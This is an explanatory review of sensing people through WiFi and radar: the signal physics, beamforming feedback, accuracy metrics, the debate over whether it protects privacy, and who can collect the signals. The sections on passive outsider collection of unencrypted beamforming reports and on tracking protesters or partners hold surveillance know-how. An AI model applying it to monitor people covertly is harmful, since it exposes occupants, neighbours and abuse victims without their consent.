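# Open models for sensing people by WiFi and radar, and the privacy risks

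## How radio signals reveal people

Radio sensing uses radio waves to find out whether someone is in a room, how they are moving or who they are, without a camera or a device on the body. It works because the human body reflects and absorbs radio waves, so the signal at a receiver changes when someone walks past, sits down or breathes. Most research uses either WiFi devices or small radars. WiFi routers, phones and laptops already measure how their signals travel in order to correct errors, while radars send out their own waves and analyse the echoes. Software uses these measurements to estimate a person's presence, movement or identity, with a trained neural network for the harder tasks. Some researchers publish these networks with open weights, which means that anyone can download and run them. Because WiFi operates inside homes and its signals pass through walls, both the technique and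 the release of the models raise privacy questions.

### Reflection and multipath

A radio wave's wavelength, the distance over which it repeats, is the speed of light divided by its frequency. The wavelength is 6 cm at 5 GHz, a common WiFi frequency, and 5 mm at 60 GHz. When the wave meets matter, some of it passes through, some bounces off and some turns into heat. *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025), a study of recognising people by WiFi, gives the example of a concrete wall, which reflects and absorbs part of the signal, so the signal behind it is weaker. A person who walks through the signal's path alters the signal differently.

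Indoors, a radio wave reaches the receiver by many routes, an effect engineers call multipath. Some of the wave travels straight across the room, and some bounces off the ceiling, a cupboard or somebody's chest. Each copy arrives with its own strength and delay, and the antenna picks up only their sum. The sum depends on each copy's phase, which is the point it has reached in its cycle, measured in degrees. Two copies in step reinforce each other, but if one travels half a wavelength further, it arrives 180 degrees out of step and the two partly cancel.

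This makes the sum sensitive to very small movements. Suppose a person sits facing a transmitter and a receiver that stand side by side, and their chest falls back 5 mm as they breathe out. The wave travels 5 mm further each way, so the reflected path grows by 10 mm. At 5 GHz that is a sixth of a wavelength, or 60 degrees of phase. At 60 GHz it is two wavelengths, or two full turns of phase. A 5 mm movement can change the path by at most 10 mm. The change is smaller when the transmitter and receiver are on different sides of the room, and movement in some directions doesn't change the path length at all.

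Whether a 60-degree phase shift noticeably changes the signal's strength is partly luck. If everything that stands still contributes a steady signal of strength 1 and the chest adds a reflection of strength 0.1, the total lies between 0.9 and 1.1, depending on the reflection's phase. In the middle of that range, a 60-degree shift takes the total from about 1.05 to 0.95. Around the top of the range, the same shift changes it by only about 0.01. Moving the antenna a few centimetres can therefore make an obvious breath almost undetectable.

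### Signal strength and channel state information

The simplest measurement of a WiFi signal is its received strength, which phones display as bars. *Rethinking RSSI for WiFi Sensing* (2026) describes it as a rounded power reading for the whole band, with no detail about individual frequencies. The paper presents a system that tracks a moving target from signal strength alone, although researchers have long considered this measurement too crude for fine-grained sensing.

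Channel state information (CSI) is much more detailed than signal strength. WiFi divides its channel into many narrow frequencies, or subcarriers, and each interacts with the room slightly differently. Todt and colleagues compare this to a prism's effect on different colours of light. For every pair of transmitting and receiving antennas, CSI records how much each subcarrier was weakened and how far its phase shifted. The receiver obtains CSI by comparing the training signal at the start of each packet with its known original form. Any difference comes from the signal's journey or from noise in the electronics. *Cross-Domain Inference for Human Localization* (2026) cites a comparison in which CSI gave roughly 20 per cent better accuracy than signal strength for the same number of input features.

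Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Path to Diversity*, a tutorial on the physics of WiFi sensing, write the channel as a sum of paths. For a single pair of antennas, at frequency f, it reads:

H(f) = a₁e^(−j2πfτ₁) + a₂e^(−j2πfτ₂) + …

Each path has one term, in which a is the path's strength and τ is its delay, the path's length divided by the speed of light. The exponential represents a rotation by an angle of 2πfτ. A moving person changes a and τ for the paths that touch the body and leaves the other paths roughly unchanged.

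This sum shows three properties of a path. The path's delay makes the phase drift steadily from one subcarrier to the next, and its direction makes the phase differ between neighbouring antennas. A change in the path's length makes the phase rotate over time, at a rate that depends on how fast the length changes, which is the Doppler effect. If someone walks at 1 m/s straight towards a transmitter and receiver placed together, the path shortens by 2 m every second, and at 5 GHz the phase turns about 33 times a second.

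An ordinary pair of WiFi devices cannot measure absolute distance accurately because the transmitter and receiver run on separate clocks. Every packet arrives with a random extra phase, and the receiver has no exact record of when the packet left. Wang and colleagues report median errors above 3 m with standard methods, compared with about 1.4 m for a prototype whose transmitter and receiver share a clock. Relative measurements are still possible because the antennas of one receiver share an oscillator and therefore have the same random phase. Multiplying one antenna's reading by the complex conjugate of another's (the same number with its phase reversed) cancels this error.

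Most of the received signal comes from walls and furniture. A common remedy is to subtract the signal's average over time, which leaves mainly the part caused by movement. In *Scale What Counts, Mask What Matters*, a study of large pretrained models for WiFi sensing, Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2025) warn that this filtering can also remove information about slow movements and posture.

Bandwidth also limits the detail WiFi can capture. According to Wang and colleagues, two reflections can be told apart only if their path lengths differ by at least c/B, the speed of light divided by the bandwidth. This is 15 m on a 20 MHz channel and roughly 1 m on a 320 MHz channel, the widest in current WiFi. Signal-processing methods can do somewhat better under favourable conditions, but the paths of waves reflected from an arm and a torso differ by far less than a metre, so WiFi does not produce anything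 like a picture of the body. A model that estimates a pose from CSI has to rely on patterns it has learned in how the combined signal fluctuates, and those patterns include the effects of the room.

### The exchange that produces beamforming feedback

A modern access point has several antennas, and by adjusting the phase at each it can make the waves reinforce one another at a particular phone or laptop. This is beamforming. To do it the access point needs to know the channel between its antennas and the device, which only the device can measure. WiFi standards since WiFi 5 therefore include a measuring routine. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback*, divide it into six steps:

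1. The access point announces that a measurement is about to take place.
2. It sends a packet that carries no data, only a known training signal.
3. The device compares what arrives with what it should have received, and so obtains a channel matrix H for each subcarrier. The matrix has one entry for each pair of antennas.
4. The device factors the matrix by singular value decomposition, H = UΣV†.
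5. It keeps the first columns of V, rewrites them as a short list of angles and rounds the angles.
6. It sends the rounded angles back, with the average signal-to-noise ratio of each data stream. This report is the beamforming feedback information (BFI), and it travels unencrypted.

Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into three factors. Each column of V is a pattern of strengths and phases across the access point's antennas, ordered from the pattern that gets through best to the one that gets through worst. Σ lists how well each pattern gets through. U holds the matching patterns at the device's end, and the dagger means swapping rows with columns and reversing every phase. The access point needs only V to work out how to drive its antennas.

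With four antennas at the access point and two data streams, the beamforming feedback matrix V holds eight complex numbers per subcarrier, which devices compress to ten angles. Many devices round five of the angles to six bits each and the other five to four, for a total of 50 bits per subcarrier. *Wi-BFI* (2023), which presents a tool for extracting this feedback, says the angles are sent unencrypted because encryption would delay them too much.

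A third party in range can therefore obtain a description of the room through passive collection, which means recording other people's traffic without transmitting anything. *Lend Me Your Beam* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of detecting occupants from outside a building, points out that the device makes the measurement indoors and sends it as digital data. A wall may cause the listener to miss some packets, but it does not degrade the measurements in those that arrive. It does degrade CSI that the listener measures directly, because the signal weakens on its way out.

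BFI contains less than CSI because it omits U, most of Σ and the absolute phase. Some of this loss is reversible. Since U†U is the identity matrix, VΣ²V† equals H†H, and the reported signal-to-noise ratios can stand in for Σ². Both Zhang and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues use this product, which preserves the phase differences between the access point's antennas and cancels the random phase that distorts CSI. According to Wang and colleagues, factoring and rounding also suppress hardware jitter, so BFI is often steadier than raw CSI. Its weakness is that reports come only when the network requests them. The eight access points that Xiao and colleagues tested produced between 9 and 17 reports a second, which is ample for a breath lasting several seconds but rather sparse for a quick gesture.

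### Millimetre-wave radar

A millimetre-wave (mmWave) radar sends out waves a few millimetres long and measures the distance, speed and direction of whatever reflects them. Its transmitter and receiver sit in one unit and share a clock, so it can measure absolute distance. The usual type sends short bursts, called chirps, that rise steadily in frequency. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has moved to a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies is proportional to the distance. For a chirp that climbs through a bandwidth B in a time T, *Doppler-Domain Respiratory Amplification for Semi-Static Human Occupancy Detection* (2026) gives the distance as d = cTf/2B, where f is the frequency difference and c is the speed of light. If a chirp climbs 4 GHz in 40 microseconds, the echo from a person 3 m away returns after 20 nanoseconds, when the transmitter is 2 MHz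 higher.

Several reflectors produce several gaps at once, and a Fourier transform, which sorts a signal into its component frequencies, separates them. It can distinguish two frequencies only if they differ by about 1/T, and putting that difference into the formula gives a range resolution of c/2B. The length of the chirp drops out and only the bandwidth counts. With 160 MHz, the width of a broad WiFi channel, the resolution is about 0.94 m. With 4 GHz it is 3.75 cm. (The WiFi limit of c/B is twice as large because it refers to the length of the whole path, out and back, whereas the radar figure refers to distance from the radar.)

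A radar measures speed by comparing the echoes of successive chirps. If the target moves slightly between chirps, the phase of its echo shifts, and a second Fourier transform converts the rate of that shift into a speed. *WaveMan* (2026), a paper on radar for humanoid robots, gives the smallest distinguishable difference in speed as the wavelength divided by twice the observation time. At 60 GHz, a radar observing for a twentieth of a second can distinguish speeds 5 cm/s apart.

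A sensor can measure a person's angle by comparing the signals that reach different antennas. An echo from the side reaches one antenna slightly before its neighbour, which creates a phase difference between them. *Why Learn What Physics Already Knows?* (2026), on estimating poses by radar, gives this difference as 2πl sin(θ)/λ, where l is the distance between the antennas, λ is the wavelength and θ is the target's angle. With antennas half a wavelength apart, a person 30 degrees off centre produces a phase difference of 90 degrees. Short wavelengths help because many antennas then fit in a small box.

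A radar with a resolution of 3.75 cm can still detect a chest that moves by 5 mm. Resolution is how far apart two reflectors must be for the radar to distinguish them, while the movement of a single reflector shows in the phase of its echo. *A Non-Invasive Path to Animal Welfare* (2025), which measured the breathing and heartbeat of rodents, calculates this movement as Δd = λΔφ/4π, where λ is the wavelength and Δφ is the change of phase in radians. At 60 GHz, two full turns of phase correspond to 5 mm, as in the earlier example. To separate breathing from heartbeat, *mmFHE* (2026), which processes radar data in encrypted form, filters the phase into a band of 0.1 to 0.5 cycles a second for breathing and 0.8 to 2 for heartbeat.

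A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, as *Person Parametric Physics-informed Representation for mmWave-based Human Pose Estimation* (2025) notes, so a person twice as far away returns a sixteenth of the power. Software subtracts the large echo from stationary objects such as walls and furniture, which can also remove a person who is sitting very still. In *M4Human*, a dataset of radar and camera recordings, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) distinguish the full three-dimensional grid of echo strengths from the point cloud, a list of only those points that stand out from their surroundings. The point cloud is much smaller, but it discards weak reflections that may have come from a hand or a foot.

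### Presence, pose and identity

Claims about radio sensing often treat tasks that place very different demands on the signal as if they were the same. Detecting presence means deciding only whether someone is there. Xiao and colleagues do this without a trained network. They look for unusually large variation in the feedback, which indicates someone moving, and for energy concentrated at one slow rhythm, which indicates someone breathing. Their method needs no recordings of people in the house where it is used.

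Pose estimation estimates the positions of body joints, typically 17 of them in three dimensions, many times a second. It needs a model trained on a large number of recordings labeled with the correct joint positions.

Identification means working out who is present. According to Todt and colleagues, most WiFi studies of it rely on how people walk. The model needs recordings of each person it is supposed to recognise. Without them, an observer can learn at most that the same unnamed person has come back. In closed-set identification, the model picks from a fixed list of known people, so it labels a stranger as someone on the list. Open-set identification adds the option of "none of them", which is harder but closer to most real situations.

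Labels for presence and identity are easy to get because the experimenters know who was in the room. Nobody can write down the coordinates of 17 joints thirty times a second, so researchers use a camera to label poses. In the early paper *Can WiFi Estimate Person Pose?* (2019), eight volunteers performed everyday actions in two rooms while the equipment recorded CSI and video simultaneously. Existing vision software can find the joints in each video frame. Training then adjusts the WiFi model until its output, computed from CSI alone, comes close to the joints from the video. The finished model doesn't need the camera and takes only radio measurements as input. Zhang and colleagues use the same method with BFI, and scale the poses by each volunteer's measured height. *Cross-Domain Inference for Human Localization* uses a depth camera.

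A model trained on labels from vision software inherits that software's mistakes, and its published score measures how closely it matches a camera's estimate of the body, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Fan and colleagues consider such labels too noisy for fine work. They attached 37 markers to each volunteer, tracked the markers with a motion-capture system and corrected the tracks frame by frame.

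### Measuring accuracy

A single accuracy percentage can hide whether a presence detector is better at recognizing occupied periods or empty ones. The true positive rate is the share of occupied periods that the system reports as occupied, and the true negative rate is the share of empty periods that it reports as empty. A device that always reports "occupied" has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of 0%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two rates, so this device scores 50%, the same as a coin toss.

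Identification systems are usually scored by how often they name the right person. That score means little without the number of people the system chose from, because guessing is right 10% of the time among ten people and 1% among a hundred. *SoK* (2025), a security review of WiFi biometrics, adds that an average hides how unevenly errors are spread across people. A system may recognise most people reliably but constantly confuse a few.

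Two measures of pose accuracy are common. MPJPE is the average distance, in millimetres, between estimated and true joint positions, so lower is better. PCK@20 is the share of estimated joints that fall within a set distance of their true positions, so higher is better. That distance is 20% of a reference body length, usually the torso. For a 500 mm torso, it is 100 mm, about the width of a hand.

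Papers calculate MPJPE and PCK in different ways. Zhang and colleagues align the estimated and true pelvis before computing MPJPE, so their figures leave out errors in where the person is in the room. *RePos* (2026), a WiFi pose method, includes those errors, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. *C-MambaPose* (2026) describes PCK@20 as a tolerance of 20 mm, whereas *RePos* uses a percentage of the torso. The millimetre reading is hard to reconcile with published scores on the dataset that both papers use. *Graph-based 3D Human Pose Estimation using WiFi Signals* (2025) lists an earlier method, DT-Pose, with 88.9% of joints within the PCK@50 tolerance and an average error of 168 mm. If that tolerance were 50 mm, the remaining joints would have to be off by more than a metre on average.

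Scores should also be compared with a baseline that ignores the radio signal. Zhang and colleagues tested one that always outputs the average pose from the training data. Its MPJPE was 129 mm, against 86 mm for their main model. A moderately low error may therefore reflect little more than the fact that people spend much of their time in similar postures.

The choice of test data matters more than any of these definitions. A random split puts data from the same people and rooms in both the training and test sets. Radio datasets often consist of long recordings cut into short pieces. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) explains, using drone signals, that pieces of one recording then end up in both sets with the same background and equipment, so a model can score well by memorising the recording. The mechanism is the same for recordings of people. Putting each whole recording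 in only one set, as Zhang and colleagues do, prevents this, but the model is still tested on people and rooms that were in its training data.

A random split doesn't measure domain shift, the loss of accuracy when a model is used with a room, person, device or layout absent from its training data. Researchers can measure this loss with the MM-Fi dataset, which covers 40 volunteers in four rooms and comes with three splits, described in *Towards Robust and Realistic Human Pose Estimation via WiFi Signals* (2025). The first is random, the second trains on 32 people and tests on the other eight, and the third trains on three rooms and tests on the fourth. DT-Pose places 57.2% of joints within the PCK@20 tolerance on the random split, 40.2% with new people and 7.9% in a new room. Jiang and colleagues found that earlier work on pretraining for WiFi sensing had tested mainly on random splits within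 a single dataset, or on narrow transfers to a new setting.

A system tested in a room it was not trained on may still have been calibrated there, meaning adjusted with recordings from that room. Zhang and colleagues left each of their three rooms out of training in turn, and accuracy in recognising activities fell by only a few percentage points. Before every session, however, they recorded several seconds of WiFi feedback in the empty room and subtracted it from what followed. A householder can easily leave a room empty for a few seconds, but someone listening from the street would have to know when it was empty, which may be what they are trying to find out.

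## Three views of radio sensing and where they disagree

Many researchers and companies describe radio sensing as a private alternative to cameras. Some security researchers describe it as a hidden means of surveillance. Others think both groups overrate what it can do outside a laboratory.

### Radio sensing as a private alternative to cameras

The best argument for radio sensing is the care of older people who live alone. Someone who falls and cannot get up may lie on the floor for a long time, which raises the risk of dehydration, hospital admission and death. *Robust Cross-Domain WiFi Fall Detection via Physics-Driven Attention-Enhanced Transformers* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to detect such a fall. A wearable alarm works only if its owner remembers to charge it and put it on, and a person who has lost consciousness cannot press a button. A camera requires nothing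 of the person, but it is most intrusive in bedrooms and bathrooms, and it can miss a fall in the dark or behind furniture. WiFi signals reach those places from equipment that most homes already have.

Some people who would live or work with the sensors share this preference. *MIRO* (2026), which describes a radar system for industrial safety, surveyed stone-cutting workers. They generally found cameras intrusive and smart bands uncomfortable or impractical for such physical work, and were much more willing to accept sensors that needed neither.

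Recent papers on large pretrained models claim in general terms that WiFi sensing protects privacy. *UniCSI Towards a Universal Wi-Fi CSI Encoder for Ubiquitous Human Sensing* (Eckhoff, Kang and colleagues, 2026) says that it "preserves privacy" compared with camera-based sensing. *AM-FM* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls WiFi an "always-on, privacy-preserving substrate". Vendors go further, and Origin Wireless AI's *How WiFi Sensing Protects Your Privacy* lists "No identifiable information" as its first protection. When the American internet provider Comcast expanded its motion-sensing service in August 2026, its executives told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the feature takes no video or photos and does not identify people.

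The IEEE Computer Society, a professional body, gives the reasoning behind such claims: WiFi and radar can detect presence and motion without recording faces, clothing or speech. This is an advantage if a recording leaks, because a person needs software to interpret a file of CSI but can understand a stolen video of a bathroom just by watching it. The advantage may shrink with time, because a better model can extract more from an old recording. Todt and colleagues gave this as a reason for restricting access to their dataset, which might allow inferences that nobody yet knows how to make.

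The claim that the signal cannot identify anyone is weaker. *Wi-Fi sensing* (Hetting, 2021) quotes Taj Manku, chief executive of the vendor Cognitive Systems, who called linking a WiFi signal to an identifiable person "science fiction". That may have fairly described the company's product, but researchers had already identified people from WiFi signals. Todt and colleagues' survey of earlier work includes a 2016 system that chose the right person out of 50 in 79.3% of cases.

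### Radio sensing as covert surveillance

Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, security researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reject the idea that systems for identifying people by WiFi protect privacy. They cite nine papers that call identification systems "privacy-preserving", and another that describes its system as one that does "not cause any privacy concerns". They regard identification by WiFi as an attack on privacy, because WiFi is everywhere, works through walls and can record people without their consent. As early as 2016, *We Can "See" You via Wi-Fi*, by Chang, Lee and colleagues, named privacy preservation as a motive for research that extended to identifying people.

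They argue that an observer can destroy someone's anonymity without learning their name, by linking two recordings of the same person, much as a commuter recognises a stranger who takes the same bus every day. For example, an oppressive state could use a coffee shop's WiFi to record people on their way to a protest, and its militia could later wait for those people to walk past the shop on an ordinary day.

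Civil rights groups often advise protesters to leave their phones at home, since a phone's network address can identify its owner. Todt and colleagues point out that this may not help. An observer can record how someone affects the signal on days when they carry the phone, use the phone's address as a label, and then recognise the same person without it. The observer needs a device within range but not the network's password. Todt told Dumé (2025), in *Is your WiFi spying on you?*, that a person who regularly passes a café with WiFi could be identified there without noticing, and that companies or public authorities could recognise them later.

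Todt and colleagues consider WiFi worse than security cameras in some ways. A camera's purpose is obvious, laws may restrict it, and people can avoid the places it covers. A router attracts no suspicion, so people behave as though nobody is watching. The researchers call this an "inverse panopticon", after a prison design in which inmates behave well because a guard might be watching at any moment. Routers and other wireless devices are also already in place, and many are insecure, so an attacker might take over somebody else's networked coffee maker instead of installing anything.

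Still, there are much easier ways to track people. The telecoms analyst Dean Bubley made this point to Hetting, mentioning cameras, microphones and the chips in phones, and Todt conceded to Dumé that security cameras and video doorbells are simpler to use. The objection is strong for most people, who carry a phone past several cameras a day, but weaker for a protester who has left their phone at home and chosen a street without cameras, since WiFi might then be the only way left to track them.

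Other researchers worry about different information. *PrivyWave* (2025), which presents a defence against wireless heartbeat monitoring, warns that a router, smart speaker or phone could measure someone's vital signs without their knowledge. Wang and colleagues add that access points able to aim sensing beams become programmable sensors, which an attacker could use to monitor the surrounding rooms. *A Tutorial-cum-Survey on Self-Supervised Learning for Wi-Fi Sensing* (2025) warns that a model trained on unlabeled data may encode breathing rates and movement habits that its developers never meant to capture, because it learns whatever distinguishes one recording from another.

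Developers often advertise the same qualities that alarm these researchers. Zhu and colleagues praise WiFi for passing through walls and working in any light. An open-source project on GitHub is advertised as sensing "through walls, in the dark, with no cameras or wearables".

### Doubts about what the systems can do

The sceptical view is that neither the benefits nor the dangers will be large if the systems fail in ordinary buildings. Wang, Pan and colleagues, who are developing fall detection, describe a "fundamental mismatch" between the usual tests and real use. Many studies train and test a model in the same room, and a model that is nearly perfect there may miss falls in a different bedroom.

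Accuracy also drops on new people. *FuseFi* (2025), a system for recognising activities, was 96.9% accurate on a random split but only 41.6% accurate on people who weren't in its training data. About two minutes of labeled recordings from each new person raised this to 91.3%. A willing user can easily provide these, but an observer would have to get them some other way.

In *Less is More*, Khamaisi and Rodrigues (2026) write that a decade of better algorithms has not produced "a single successful commercial product". They placed nine cheap WiFi boards in a living room for 12 days and trained models to tell when it was occupied, always testing them on a later day. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen occupied period than to a randomly chosen empty one. Guessing gives 0.5. A single link between two boards reached 0.541, and all 72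 links together reached 0.489. The models stayed close to chance even in the room where they had been trained, with the furniture kept in place.

Khamaisi and Rodrigues attribute this to links that crossed parts of the room where nobody moved and so added mostly noise. But the full network took only 1.4 readings a second from each link, and the models relied on simple statistics of signal strength. The result is weak evidence about WiFi in general because it comes from one living room with this equipment.

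Identification becomes harder when several people move at once, because the receiver picks up their combined effect. In *Why Commodity WiFi Sensors Fail at Multi-Person Gait Identification*, Custance, Khan and Parkinson (2026) recorded ten volunteers on cheap sensors, including walks in pairs and groups of five. They tried six methods of separating the signals, and the best reached 56% accuracy. This matters for the coffee-shop example because people often walk to protests in groups. The researchers conclude that the commercial claims and the assumed threats may need revision, but they used only signal amplitudes and do not claim that better hardware would have the same limit.

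There is also evidence against the sceptics. Wang, Pan and colleagues report that their fall detector was 98.8% accurate in new rooms, without calibration. That doesn't establish how often it would raise a false alarm at home. The detector classifies five-second windows, and there are 17,280 of them in a day, so a 1.2% error rate would mean about 200 mistakes a day, nearly all of them false alarms. The real number could be much lower, because a home is empty or still for much of the day, but measuring it would require long recordings of ordinary life.

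Simple motion detection is already in wide use, so the claim that no product has succeeded is hard to maintain. *Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2025) cites a deployment on more than 10 million routers that detected motion with 92.6% accuracy in various homes and cut false alarms from 63.1% to 8.4%. Comcast now offers motion detection to millions of customers but does not guarantee its performance, according to Gizmodo's *Millions of Comcast WiFi Routers Can Now Tell When You're Moving Around*. The doubts are more convincing for ambitious claims, such as the claim that RuView, an open project, can estimate pose and heart rate through walls. CNX Software (2026) reports that some critics call the project a fake.

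A researcher can hold more than one of these views. Two months after the living-room study, its co-author Rodrigues (2026) warned the public that relatively simple technology can analyse the body's effect on WiFi with high accuracy. Rodrigues's own experiment did not find high accuracy, though one can reasonably doubt a technology's present abilities and still worry about where it is heading.

### What "privacy-preserving" means

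Some of the disagreement is about what "privacy-preserving" means. A system might be called that because it takes no image, because it does not reveal identity, or because nobody can use it on people without their consent. "Visual privacy", a phrase Zhu and colleagues also use, refers only to the first of these, while "privacy-preserving" does not distinguish among them. *MIRO* calls radar privacy-preserving although the "I" in its name stands for identity, and the datasets that Eckhoff and colleagues collected include three for telling between 11 and 14 people apart. *MMVR* (2024), a radar dataset, is more careful, stating that radar raises fewer privacy concerns than a camera but could be used to estimate a person's gender, height and gait.

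*Invisible Walls* (2026) uses "privacy-preserving" to describe a method of blocking unauthorised sensing, so the same label can refer to a sensor or to a defence against one.

A patient might agree to a fall detector in the bathroom mainly because it takes no images. Anonymity would be useless to them, since the carer must know whose home to visit. But their consent to fall detection covers other things the signal can reveal only if somebody has explained them. For example, a notice from Parks Associates, a research firm, describes a Cognitive Systems product for caregivers as "privacy-first" and lists sleep patterns and changes of routine among the things it tracks.

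A guest may not know that a home has motion sensing. Comcast's feature is off until the customer turns it on, but turning it on also affects everyone who visits. The system does not need to identify the guest, because the host knows who is staying there. Comcast makes the user responsible for complying with the law and reserves the right to disclose motion data without further notice in investigations, in legal disputes or under a court order. The security writer Bruce Schneier commented in *Wireless Routers as Motion Detectors* (2026) that the feature "sounds like a great surveillance tool".

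A neighbour behind the wall doesn't have even the choice a customer has. They may have no sensing product and no relationship with the person listening. *Invisible Walls* points out that the signals that expose someone need not come from their own devices. A listener who detects movement in the flat next door can usually work out who is moving from the address, even without a picture or a name.

The hardest case is an abusive partner who controls the router. According to Gizmodo, Comcast's app displays live motion and a feed of recent activity, and sends notifications with separate settings for when people are home, asleep or away. If the abuser lives with only one other person, these features could show when that person gets up at night or comes home. Hetting mentions an alert for children who fail to return from school on time, and an abuser could use the same alert to monitor an adult.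 The system takes no images, identifies nobody and has the account holder's permission, but none of this protects the victim. Encryption would not help either, because the abuser is the authorised user. A camera would reveal more, but the victim could see it and cover the lens.

### The factual questions

Who can obtain useful measurements determines whose behaviour needs to change. If only the owner of a network can, consent rules and limits on products could prevent much of the harm. These measures would do little against a stranger outside who can record the signals without joining the network.

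Accuracy has to be judged separately for each task. The abusive partner needs only motion detection, the state in the protest example needs reliable identification, and a carer needs a detector that rarely misses a fall or raises a false alarm.

Whether models work in new rooms matters more to some users than to others. A care company has to serve thousands of homes, and Wang, Pan and colleagues consider it impractical to collect examples of falls in each one. A stalker may care about only one home and have months to record it. Poor performance in new rooms could therefore hold back fall detection and make mass tracking difficult, while doing little to protect an individual from a patient stalker who can label the recordings.

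A good defence would block strangers without disabling a sensor the occupant wants, and Wang and colleagues set this as a goal for future work. Todt told Dumé that even a better WiFi standard would have limited effect because millions of vulnerable devices are already in use.

The effect of publishing open weights depends on these answers. The risk to assess is the marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. An abusive partner who already has a working app gains little from downloading a model. A stranger with few labeled recordings might gain more, since Zhu and colleagues found on public benchmarks that pretraining can reduce the labeled data a task requires. The stranger gains little if the model fails in the victim's home, and a model that fails this way is also of little use to a carer.

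## Who can collect the signal, and with what equipment

Anyone in range can record BFI because it is sent unencrypted, but collecting CSI requires a receiver whose software can read it. This difference largely determines what a stranger can do. It matters less to a network's owner, and hardly at all to a company that writes the software for its own routers.

| Collector | What they can record | Network password | Special chip or firmware | Position |
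| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsider within range | BFI from every device that reports it; CSI between the access point and their own receiver | Not needed | Only for CSI | Anywhere in range for BFI; for CSI, a place where people disturb the path to the receiver |
| Someone who controls a device inside | The same, from indoors | Not needed for recording, but they must control the device | Only for CSI | Wherever the device happens to stand |
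| Owner of the network | BFI, and CSI if the equipment supports it | Already known | Built into some products | The owner's choice |
| Manufacturer or internet provider | CSI or motion records from its own products | Not needed | The company supplies the firmware | Wherever customers put the products |

### Why CSI was hard to obtain

Every modern WiFi receiver measures CSI, but the network card normally uses it only to correct errors and does not share it with other programs. Todt and colleagues explain that reading it requires modified firmware, the card's built-in software, and that such firmware exists for only a few chips. Many of these chips are from older generations such as WiFi 4, according to Zhang and colleagues.

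For years the usual choice was the Intel 5300, a network card released in 2008. Of the 24 earlier CSI identification systems in Todt and colleagues' survey, 19 used this card, and researchers were still publishing studies with it in 2023.

Later tools gave researchers access to wider channels. *BeamSense* (2023), a paper on sensing with beamforming feedback, reviews these tools. Software-defined radios, which do in software what a WiFi chip does in hardware, reached only 40 MHz of bandwidth. Tools for commercial cards reached 80 MHz and then 160 MHz. Going from 40 to 160 MHz reduces the smallest path difference a receiver can resolve from 7.5 m to about 1.9 m, by the c/B rule. A collector does not always get this finer resolution, because many transmissions use only part of the channel. In Todt and colleagues' recordings on a 160 MHz channel, about 80% of the CSI readings covered 53 subcarriers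 and only about 16% covered 2,025.

Microcontrollers, small computers on a single chip, have made CSI much cheaper to collect. The ESP32 has built-in WiFi and costs a few dollars, and its manufacturer's software can report CSI. *Optimising for Dense Deployments in Commercial Ambient Human Sensing with WiFi CSI* uses it for a home sensing system because it is cheaper and easier to find than the usual CSI equipment. The paper also notes that packets often go missing and that researchers rely too heavily on interpolation to fill the gaps. Cheap hardware also doesn't guarantee a useful signal, as Khamaisi and Rodrigues found with nine inexpensive boards in their living room.

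Besides price and firmware, receiver placement is a difficulty, because a CSI receiver measures only the paths between the transmitter and itself. A collector can measure CSI from packets addressed to another device, such as a television, but the measurement describes the paths to the collector's receiver, not to the television. To monitor a hallway, the collector must put the receiver where people in the hallway disturb the signal, and each additional viewpoint requires another receiver.

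### Why BFI is easier to collect

Any WiFi card can record the beamforming feedback information (BFI) reports that a household's devices send, according to Todt and colleagues. The network's password protects the contents of traffic but not these reports.

The recording equipment can be simpler than the devices it monitors. Xiao and colleagues used a single-antenna receiver to capture feedback about a link with four antennas at one end and two at the other, across 234 subcarriers. Measuring that channel directly would take more than one antenna, but the feedback packet already contains the measurements, so the receiver only needs enough signal to decode it.

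One receiver can also capture BFI from every viewpoint at once. Todt and colleagues recorded volunteers walking past four sets of antennas, three at different positions around the path and one mounted higher up. They needed a working receiver at each of the four to collect CSI, but a single recorder collected the BFI reports from all four devices. That recorder was not part of the network and could be anywhere in range. BFI gave a much lower rate, about 10 readings a second compared with about 285 for CSI.

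The range is long enough for someone to listen from outside a house. Xiao and colleagues placed their receiver 20 m away and found that the method could work at greater distances. This is partly because manufacturers usually configure devices to send feedback with simple modulation and strong error correction, which helps an eavesdropper as well as the access point receive it reliably. People walking past the receiver don't distort the measurements, since the device inside the house has already made them.

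An outsider cannot control where the household keeps its devices, which determines the viewpoints, or how the access point and its users behave, which affects the number of reports. Todt and colleagues generated heavy traffic to get a steady supply of measurements, which a purely passive listener cannot do. Xiao and colleagues assume that the access point has more than one antenna and that the reporting devices stay still, which is more likely for a television than for a phone in somebody's pocket.

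### How many devices expose CSI or BFI

Fewer than 6% of WiFi devices in use allow CSI extraction, according to Zhang and colleagues and Todt and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues put the share at about 6%. These estimates are not independent, because all three papers cite the same citywide survey of WiFi devices, reported in *Enabling Ubiquitous WiFi Sensing with Beamforming Reports* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023).

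Todt and colleagues write that over half of deployed devices supported BFI in 2023, whereas Xiao and colleagues, citing the same survey, write "over 73%". The survey's abstract gives neither percentage, but describes access to CSI as "extremely limited" and support for beamforming as "extensive".

The two percentages may refer to different groups of devices. Xiao and colleagues' 73% could be a share of devices that follow WiFi 5 or a later standard, while Todt and colleagues refer to all deployed devices. If three-quarters of deployed devices followed those standards, 73% of that group would be about 55% of all devices, and both papers would be right. "Over half" is the safer figure because it is compatible with both papers. The share has probably risen since 2023 as people have replaced older equipment.

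An eavesdropper who wants CSI can buy the one suitable receiver they need, so it hardly matters how rare such chips are in other people's homes. The 6% figure for CSI matters more to someone who wants to turn an existing device into a sensor. The BFI figure, by contrast, indicates how many devices send out measurements that a stranger could record.

A household is exposed if at least one of its devices reports BFI. Suppose half of all devices do, and a home has five devices chosen at random. The chance that none reports is one in 32, so about 97% of such homes would be exposed. Devices in a real home are not a random sample, since people with an old router often have other old devices. Devices also report BFI only when the access point requests it. But many homes have far more than five devices, and Comcast (2026) puts the average for its own customers at 36.

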